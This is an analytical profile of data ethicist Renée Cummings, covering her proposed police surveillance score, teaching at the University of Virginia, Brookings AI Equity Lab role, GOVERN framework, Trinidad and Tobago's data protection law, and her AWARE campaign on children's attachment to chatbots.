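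Even a complete list of what each agency owns wouldn't be enough to produce a score by zip code. A city police department, a sheriff, a campus force and the state police may all operate in one zip code, and a department may put most of its cameras in a few neighbourhoods, so the designers would also need to know where the devices are. NYU Tandon's *Community surveillance public datasets* describes a student project on a narrower version of the problem. The students planned to score neighbourhoods on video surveillance alone, using the locations of thousands of police and private cameras, and to combine this with census survey data on who lives there. They hoped to extend the method to facial recognition and body-worn cameras later. Starting with one technology avoids most of the trouble of weighting different technologies, and Cummings's team might have produced a usable tool sooner that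 way.

Finally, someone would have to check the score against outcomes not used to calculate it, such as mistaken stops, searches that find nothing, or complaints that investigators uphold. A simple correlation would not be enough, because police often install technology where crime is already high, and those places have more stops anyway. A better test would be to follow similar areas over time and see whether mistaken stops rise more in those that adopt a high-scoring technology. Without such a test, people could still use the score to learn what equipment their police have, but it would be hard to justify calling it a measure of impact.

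Cummings's current profile at the UVA School of Data Science lists algorithmic policing and surveillance technology among her research areas but does not mention the score.

### The Public Interest Technology University Network

Cummings took on a second role at UVA in autumn 2021, going by the dates in UVA Today's *Promoting the Public Good*. She and Jonathan Goodall, a professor of civil engineering, began a three-year term as co-leaders of the university's part in the Public Interest Technology University Network. Public interest technology means designing and using technology to serve the public, and developing it with the communities it affects. The network had 43 member institutions at the time. New America, a think tank, had convened it in 2019 with the Ford and Hewlett foundations, and UVA was one of its 21 founding members.

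Members work together on courses, faculty training and support for students who want to enter the field, and the network gives them grants. Goodall had won one in 2020, among three that UVA had received by then. It was to strengthen a fellowship programme, run by a UVA engineering lab and a local nonprofit, in which Charlottesville residents define and carry out civic projects. His research, on flooding and smart cities, is quite different from Cummings's. The pair's job was to connect UVA researchers with one another and to lead UVA teams in projects with other members.

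The grant came before Cummings joined, and the rest of the article describes plans, so her contribution is unclear. Her undated profile lists her as co-director of the network at UVA, but the original term would have ended around autumn 2024.

### Professor of practice

Under its advertised terms, the residency could last at most two years, which would have taken Cummings to October 2022. The host's page for her public talk in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on November 14 that year, Johnson Center for Philanthropy's *Disrupting Data Injustice* (2022), still introduces her as UVA's first "Data Ethicist in Residence". A profile by the UVA School of Data Science, apparently from January 2023, describes her as previously data activist in residence and "now a Professor of Practice". She therefore held that post by about the start of 2023, though the profile gives no exact date for the appointment.

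Universities appoint professors of practice mainly for their professional experience. UVA has a "practice track" for them within what it calls the academic general faculty. *Two positions at U of Virginia School of Data Science*, a job notice that Driscoll circulated to other researchers, offers a post on that track as an alternative to a tenured professorship. The track suits Cummings, whose experience is in journalism, therapy and police training. None of the accounts of her education lists a doctorate.

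Sources differ on her exact title. A 2023 biography from DataEthics4All gives "Assistant Professor of the Practice in Data Science". Ganglani's 2024 Fortune report, *Data activist Renée Cummings says there's an important question to ask*, uses that title in a photo caption and "professor of practice" in the text. Her official UVA profile gives "Professor of Practice in Data Science", and Brookings uses it too, so it is the better form to use. The longer title may have been her formal rank and "professor of practice" the general name for the job, or UVA may have promoted her since.

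Later sources also use her old title. Cardinal News' *If we want AI to work fairly* (2024) calls her both a professor and the university's data activist in residence, as did the host of Pondering AI in 2026. Both came well after the residency's two-year limit, so the title is better read as a description of what she is known for than as evidence that she still holds the post.

### Teaching and publications

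Cummings was lecturing on big data ethics in the data science master's programme by autumn 2021, while she was still in residence. She told UVA Today that UVA students most often ask her, "How do I make a difference?"

Cummings describes her teaching most clearly in a 2026 interview with Pondering AI. Data scientists usually plan a data pipeline, the steps that take data from collection through cleaning and analysis to use. Her version also includes what happens to the data afterwards. She asks her students which "trust pipeline" and which "governance pipeline" should go with it, because "every data decision is a governance decision". A team that leaves governance until the product is finished has therefore already made most of the choices.

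Licence plate readers make a good example, though she did not work through one herself. When a city decides where to put the cameras, the trust question is whether drivers know about them, and the governance question is who approved the sites. Once the software matches plates against a list of stolen cars, some matches will be wrong, and someone has to decide whether an officer must check the plate by eye before stopping the driver. A 30-day storage limit raises questions such as whether other agencies have made copies and who confirms that the police delete the records. A student who planned only the data pipeline could build an accurate plate reader without answering any of these questions.

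Cummings said she has a class of "over 100 sometimes", and that many of the students already work as data scientists, some at leading companies. She also cheerfully called it the best data ethics class in the whole world. Her enrollment figure is a rough estimate, and she didn't say whether it covers one course or several. If it is about right, her teaching may have more practical effect than the force score has had so far, since these students can immediately use what they learn in their jobs.

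Her scholarly output is harder to assess because her UVA School of Data Science profile has no list of publications, though it refers to her research and "scholarship" on several subjects, including data justice and data trauma. University profiles are often incomplete, and she may have written for journals or reports that this one leaves out. Her ideas about data trauma and algorithmic force are therefore easiest to find in interviews, talks and university news stories, where she had little room to set out definitions or evidence.

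## Advisory roles, honors and current work

Alongside her post at Virginia, Cummings advises several organisations that work on AI policy. In 2026 she has also been promoting GOVERN, her framework for organisations that use AI, and AWARE, her campaign about children and chatbots.

### Brookings and the AI Equity Lab

Her best-documented advisory role is at the Brookings Institution, whose AI Equity Lab studies how AI systems can discriminate in areas such as criminal justice, health care, hiring, housing and voting. According to its web page, the lab runs workshops and publishes research, and it planned a directory of under-represented experts for journalists and policymakers to consult.

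Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, explained the lab's approach at the center's December 2024 event, *Why an Equity Lens Is Critical*. She said the lab starts with a field of work and then turns to the technology, so people who know hospitals or courts discuss the risks alongside people who know AI. One of her examples was a woman in Detroit whom police arrested for robbery when she was eight months pregnant. Facial recognition software had matched her through a 2015 photo, but the actual robber was not pregnant.

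In its first year the lab brought together more than 100 experts in journalism, education, health care and criminal justice, about 70 of whom worked on education. Turner Lee said papers on journalism, health care and education would come out within about two weeks. She didn't mention one on criminal justice, Cummings's field, although the lab had a working group on it.

Accounts of Cummings's role in the lab vary. All Tech Is Human, a technology think tank where she is also a fellow, calls her the lab's co-director, as do the T&T Guardian and the show notes for her 2026 podcast interview. The lab's page credits Turner Lee with creating and leading it, with "key advisement" from Cummings. Her Brookings profile doesn't mention the lab. At the 2024 event, Turner Lee called herself the founder and Cummings "my co-chair".

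Turner Lee said she sketched the idea on a napkin in December 2023, but also that she and Cummings "put this together" after talking about the trauma in AI systems' data. Data trauma is one of Cummings's main themes, so she probably shaped the lab's thinking from early on. The lab's page probably dates from its first months, because it describes most of the lab's work as still to come and gives Cummings a more junior title than she has now. Her role may have grown since. "Co-chair" is the best-supported title, because the founder used it.

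### Other advisory posts

The World Economic Forum lists Cummings as a member of its Data Equity Council and its AI Governance Alliance. Data equity means collecting and using data in ways that are fair to the people it describes. The Forum's profile of her lists no reports she worked on, but she may have contributed to some, since groups like these often publish collectively.

She belongs to the Global Academic Network at the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington. Big Data Forum TT's 2023 speaker biography, *Prof. Renée Cummings*, and the T&T Guardian's June 2025 profile call her a member. By June 2026 the newspaper was calling her co-chair, so she probably took that post in the intervening year. None of these accounts describes what the network has produced. All Tech Is Human made her its first senior fellow for AI, data and public policy, but its page doesn't list any publications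 from the fellowship.

The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs lists her as a former member of the advisory board for its AI & Equality Initiative. Her Brookings profile still lists her on the Council's "board of advisors", which is out of date and makes the role sound broader than it was. The Council's page on her features only one piece of her work, the 2021 podcast in which she set out questions to ask about police data.

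The June 2025 profile in the T&T Guardian said her ideas had influenced the US Senate and the Supreme Court of Brazil, but it gave no date, event or document for either claim. All Tech Is Human says only that her audiences have included policymakers in the Senate. Speaking to policymakers doesn't show that she influenced them. Evidence of that would be something like a bill that adopted her proposal or a ruling that cited her. The Brazilian claim has even less support, since none of her other biographies mentions the court.

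In June 2025 Cummings taught "From Data Trauma to Data Justice" to 70 judges at Northern Illinois University's law school, the T&T Guardian reported. The newspaper seems to place the session on the morning of a day when she attended an afternoon ceremony in Brooklyn, so either she taught it remotely or the date is wrong. In 2023 she led a masterclass on big data and AI in Trinidad and Tobago's Parliament, in partnership with the United Nations, according to an earlier profile in the newspaper.

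### Honors

VentureBeat (2023), an American technology news site, gave Cummings its award for "Generative AI Diversity and Inclusion" at its annual conference in San Francisco. The World Economic Forum's profile calls this an "AI Innovator Award", which is easy to confuse with VentureBeat's Generative AI Innovator of the Year award, which went to OpenAI. VentureBeat praised her mentoring, teaching and advocacy, and said she had been using generative AI to create solutions in criminal justice and policing, but did not name one.

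Several biographies place her among the top 100 women in AI ethics, a reference to the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" list, which Women in AI Ethics (2025) says is not a ranking. The 2023 speaker biography dates her listing to 2020. That could mean the 2020 list or the 2021 list, which, according to Women in AI Ethics' *About*, the organisers planned to unveil in December 2020 at a summit where Cummings was a speaker. She is not on the Women in AI Ethics list for 2022. Around 2020, Lighthouse3, the consulting firm that started the list, also named her as one of the organisation's volunteer leaders for the United States, whose job included nominating other women.

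On June 27, 2025, the courts of Kings County (Brooklyn) honored Cummings at their Caribbean Heritage Month celebration. The Brooklyn Eagle, a local newspaper, independently confirmed this and reported that she urged Caribbean people to see themselves as innovators as well as users of technology. The T&T Guardian identified the honor as the Caribbean American Leadership Award from the Kings County Supreme Court, which is a trial court and not the state's highest. The T&T Guardian also reported that she received a proclamation from the district attorney, Eric Gonzalez, and that she won a Women in AI award for North America the same month.

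### GOVERN and AI policy in Trinidad and Tobago

Cummings described GOVERN to the T&T Guardian in an interview that the University of Virginia School of Data Science dates to June 28, 2026. She was still preparing the framework, which she presents as a blueprint for executives. The newspaper listed the framework's six headings but not the details under them. The questions below are invented examples of what each heading might mean for a bank that wants software to screen loan applications.

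| Part of GOVERN | A question the bank might ask |
| --- | --- |
| Governance | Who can approve buying the software? |
| Oversight | Who checks its decisions once it is running? |
| Value creation | Does it save enough time or money to be worth using? |
| Ethics and accountability | Who explains a refusal to the applicant? |
| Risk management | What happens if it starts rejecting good borrowers? |
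| National and organisational readiness | Are the bank's data, its staff and the country's laws ready for it? |

Most of these questions would apply to any large purchase, and the first four overlap, though the acronym lists them separately. Whether GOVERN is useful will depend on details such as what evidence a manager needs before launch and who has the power to switch a system off.

Her case for the framework starts with her home country, Trinidad and Tobago, one of the few countries with a ministry for AI. She said the country had committed "an extraordinary amount of resources" to the technology. But it had no national strategy, and its data protection law was not fully in force. She argued that readiness begins inside each organisation, a view that supports the product she is preparing to offer them.

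She called the law the Data Protection Act of 2012. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Data Protection in Trinidad and Tobago*, gives the title as the Data Protection Act, 2011, and dates its first sections to January 6, 2012, when they took effect. Two more provisions, on disclosure by public bodies, followed on August 23, 2021, according to DataGuidance, a legal research service. Cummings is right about the main point, because much of the Act is still not in force and DLA Piper reports no timetable for the rest. The country does have a data protection commissioner with a staff, but the office has little legal power, according to TechNewsTT's *The data privacy issues in TT's national ID platform*, an opinion piece from mid-2026.

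Bringing the whole Act into force, as she wants, would still leave some gaps. A 2018 government review found that the Act fell short of international practice on online privacy, electronic marketing and telling people about data breaches, according to the University of the West Indies guide *Data Protection Laws*.

The government broadly agrees with her on the goals. In March 2023 a ministry lawyer told a parliamentary committee that work was under way to bring the full Act into force but that existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Ministry official* (2023). The T&T Guardian reported that by June 2026 the AI ministry was seeking both full enactment and a national strategy. The country was also closer to having a strategy than Cummings's remarks suggested. In February 2026 more than 50 people met at the University of the West Indies to review a UNESCO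 assessment of the country's AI readiness that is meant to inform a national roadmap, according to UWI (2026).

Cummings disagrees with the government mainly about what to do first. She thinks the legal foundation should come first. The minister, Dominic Smith, has put training citizens to use AI at the centre of policy, and his ministry has already launched Anansi, an AI-powered national digital assistant (Trinidad and Tobago Newsday, *Could AI be Trinidad and Tobago’s new 'oil and gas' frontier?*, 2025).

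Outside assessments are mixed. Shurland George, Trinidad and Tobago's researcher for the Global Index on Responsible AI, told the T&T Guardian in July 2026 that the country had some of the underlying conditions for governing AI but lacked specific policies and protections, which supports Cummings's view. *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report, is more favourable. It presents Trinidad and Tobago as a country others can learn from because its government has to make real decisions about AI in public services with limited resources. The UNDP also backs the national AI assessment, so its view is not fully independent. That view is still compatible with Cummings's, since a government can learn a lot from using AI before it has good rules.

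Cummings cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of what can go wrong. The tax authorities, using an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. But the Netherlands, as a member of the European Union, already had a working data protection law. The scandal is therefore better evidence for her point about oversight inside organisations than for her point about the Act.

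Cummings said AI would take jobs only from people who fail to learn new skills, but she also warned that it could undermine work in calypso, soca and other creative fields, particularly some jobs that women do. These comments are hard to reconcile, because a soca songwriter could become very good at using AI and still lose commissions to cheap generated music.

### AWARE and children's attachment to chatbots

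AWARE very likely stands for "algorithmic wellness and responsible engagement", the name Cummings gave in her July 2026 interview on Pondering AI. The show notes give it as "algorithmic awareness and responsible engagement", but those initials don't spell AWARE.

The campaign concerns children who become emotionally attached to chatbots. Cummings worries that they will confide in a system that neither they nor its developers fully understand, and that they will come to expect relationships to be "frictionless". She also mentioned grooming and suicide, and said one teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot was enough for her to see a problem, just as one wrongful death is enough in policing. One such death is a good reason to start investigating, but choosing a response requires knowing how common serious harm is and which children are most at risk.

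She calls this a public health matter, which generally means trying to prevent harm across a population before individuals need treatment. She compared giving a child a phone to use alone in a bedroom to dropping a 10-year-old at a nightclub. AWARE is meant to teach families what healthy use looks like and encourage parents to ask what their children do online.

Her other comparisons were with flammable pyjamas, lead in babies' rattles and plastic bags. She also wants to revisit a 1969 law on toy safety, probably the US Child Protection and Toy Safety Act. These examples support stronger measures than an awareness campaign. A parent can keep a plastic bag away from a toddler after reading its warning, but only the manufacturer can make pyjamas less flammable. If chatbots encourage attachment by design, they are more like the pyjamas, and rules for developers would probably protect more children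 than advice to families.

Rebecca Winthrop, another scholar at the Brookings Institution, directs its Center for Universal Education. On May 26, 2026, she opened a Brookings event about treating AI companion bots as a public health issue and a new framework for regulating them.

It isn't clear what AWARE has done so far. The podcast's host said Cummings had "kicked off" the campaign, and Cummings explained its aims, but neither mentioned a launch date, a partner, teaching materials or a school that had taken part.

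### Her 2026 views on AI governance and safety

In the same interview, Cummings gave the people trying to govern AI an A for perseverance and attitude over the past five years, but she was much more critical of their results. She said the field had moved from talking about diversity and justice to talking about responsible AI and then AI safety, without producing the response its members hoped for. Meanwhile, generative AI arrived, followed by agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own.

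She thinks AI is hard to govern partly because it is invisible. When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person may not know that an algorithm was involved, let alone what data it used. She also blames experts for talking mostly to one another, writing frameworks that the public has never heard of, and repeatedly meeting to discuss the same questions. She wants more young people and other members of the public in those discussions, and rules that can change as the technology does.

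Her account of AI safety is mostly about how systems already in use harm people. She described a kind of "mental red teaming" in which she asks who a system would hurt, who would be at a disadvantage and whether anyone should build it at all. (Red teams deliberately look for ways to make a system fail.) She mentioned superintelligence only as another thing people were still trying to define, and did not discuss how to keep control of a system more capable than its developers.

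Cummings's thinking has changed most on who is vulnerable to algorithmic harm. When she started, she said, "vulnerable" meant Black, Brown and poor people. She now thinks it means "all of us", because an algorithm can work against anyone on the basis of age, gender, sexuality, location or type of job. She is right that the risk is widespread, and the wider definition may win support from people who had thought algorithmic harm didn't affect them.

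It also has a drawback, because a category that includes everyone doesn't help a regulator with limited staff decide whom to protect first. A lawyer and a day labourer might both receive a wrong score from the same software, but the lawyer is much more likely to spot the mistake, contest it and get by in the meantime. Cummings seems to recognise this, since she also warned against deploying AI in communities that are "already vulnerable". It would be clearer to say that everyone is exposed to these systems and that some people are much less able to recover when the systems make mistakes.

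She was fairly pessimistic about giving the public an equal say. She thought that chance had been lost long ago, when people began posting about their lives on social media without knowing where the data would go. She put more hope in legislation and court cases, especially those about harm to children. She also called for better risk assessment, remedies for harm and greater honesty from the people who build AI, but did not say which uses she would ban or who should enforce the rules.

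### Crime in Trinidad and Tobago in 2026

Cummings still comments on crime in her native Trinidad and Tobago. After the government declared a state of emergency on March 3, 2026, following a spate of homicides, she accused the authorities of "strategic bankruptcy" in a social media post reported by the local radio station 103FM. She had criticised emergency powers on similar grounds in 2011, but this time she proposed a more specific alternative, which was to study patterns of retaliation, the networks behind the violence, and the points where investigations and prosecutions stall.

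She also objected to officials calling whole communities "hot spots" or, more recently, "zones". In a Facebook post, she explained that criminologists use "hot spot" for very small places, such as an address, a junction or a stretch of one street. She argued that applying the term to a whole community stigmatises the residents and sends police to the wrong places. 103FM covered the post in *Criminologist Slams ‘Hot-Spot’ Crime Strategy as Stigmatizing and Ineffective*, which had appeared by April 2026.

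To illustrate the second effect, suppose a district has 200 street segments, half of its shootings happen on ten of them, and the police can spare 20 hours of patrol a day. If they treat the whole district as a hot spot and spread the patrols evenly, each segment gets six minutes. Concentrating on the ten worst segments would give each of those two hours.

Precise maps also have limits, because gang members who want revenge may follow a target to another street. Police would therefore also need the work on networks and retaliation that she recommended in March. Neither of 103FM's reports includes a police response or crime figures, so they don't show whether the emergency reduced killings or how precisely officers chose where to patrol.

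Hot-spot maps also rely on police data, which Cummings distrusts as a basis for risk assessment tools. The data is less of a problem for murder, because police learn of most killings wherever they happen, so a map of homicides would be a safer guide for police than a map of drug arrests.
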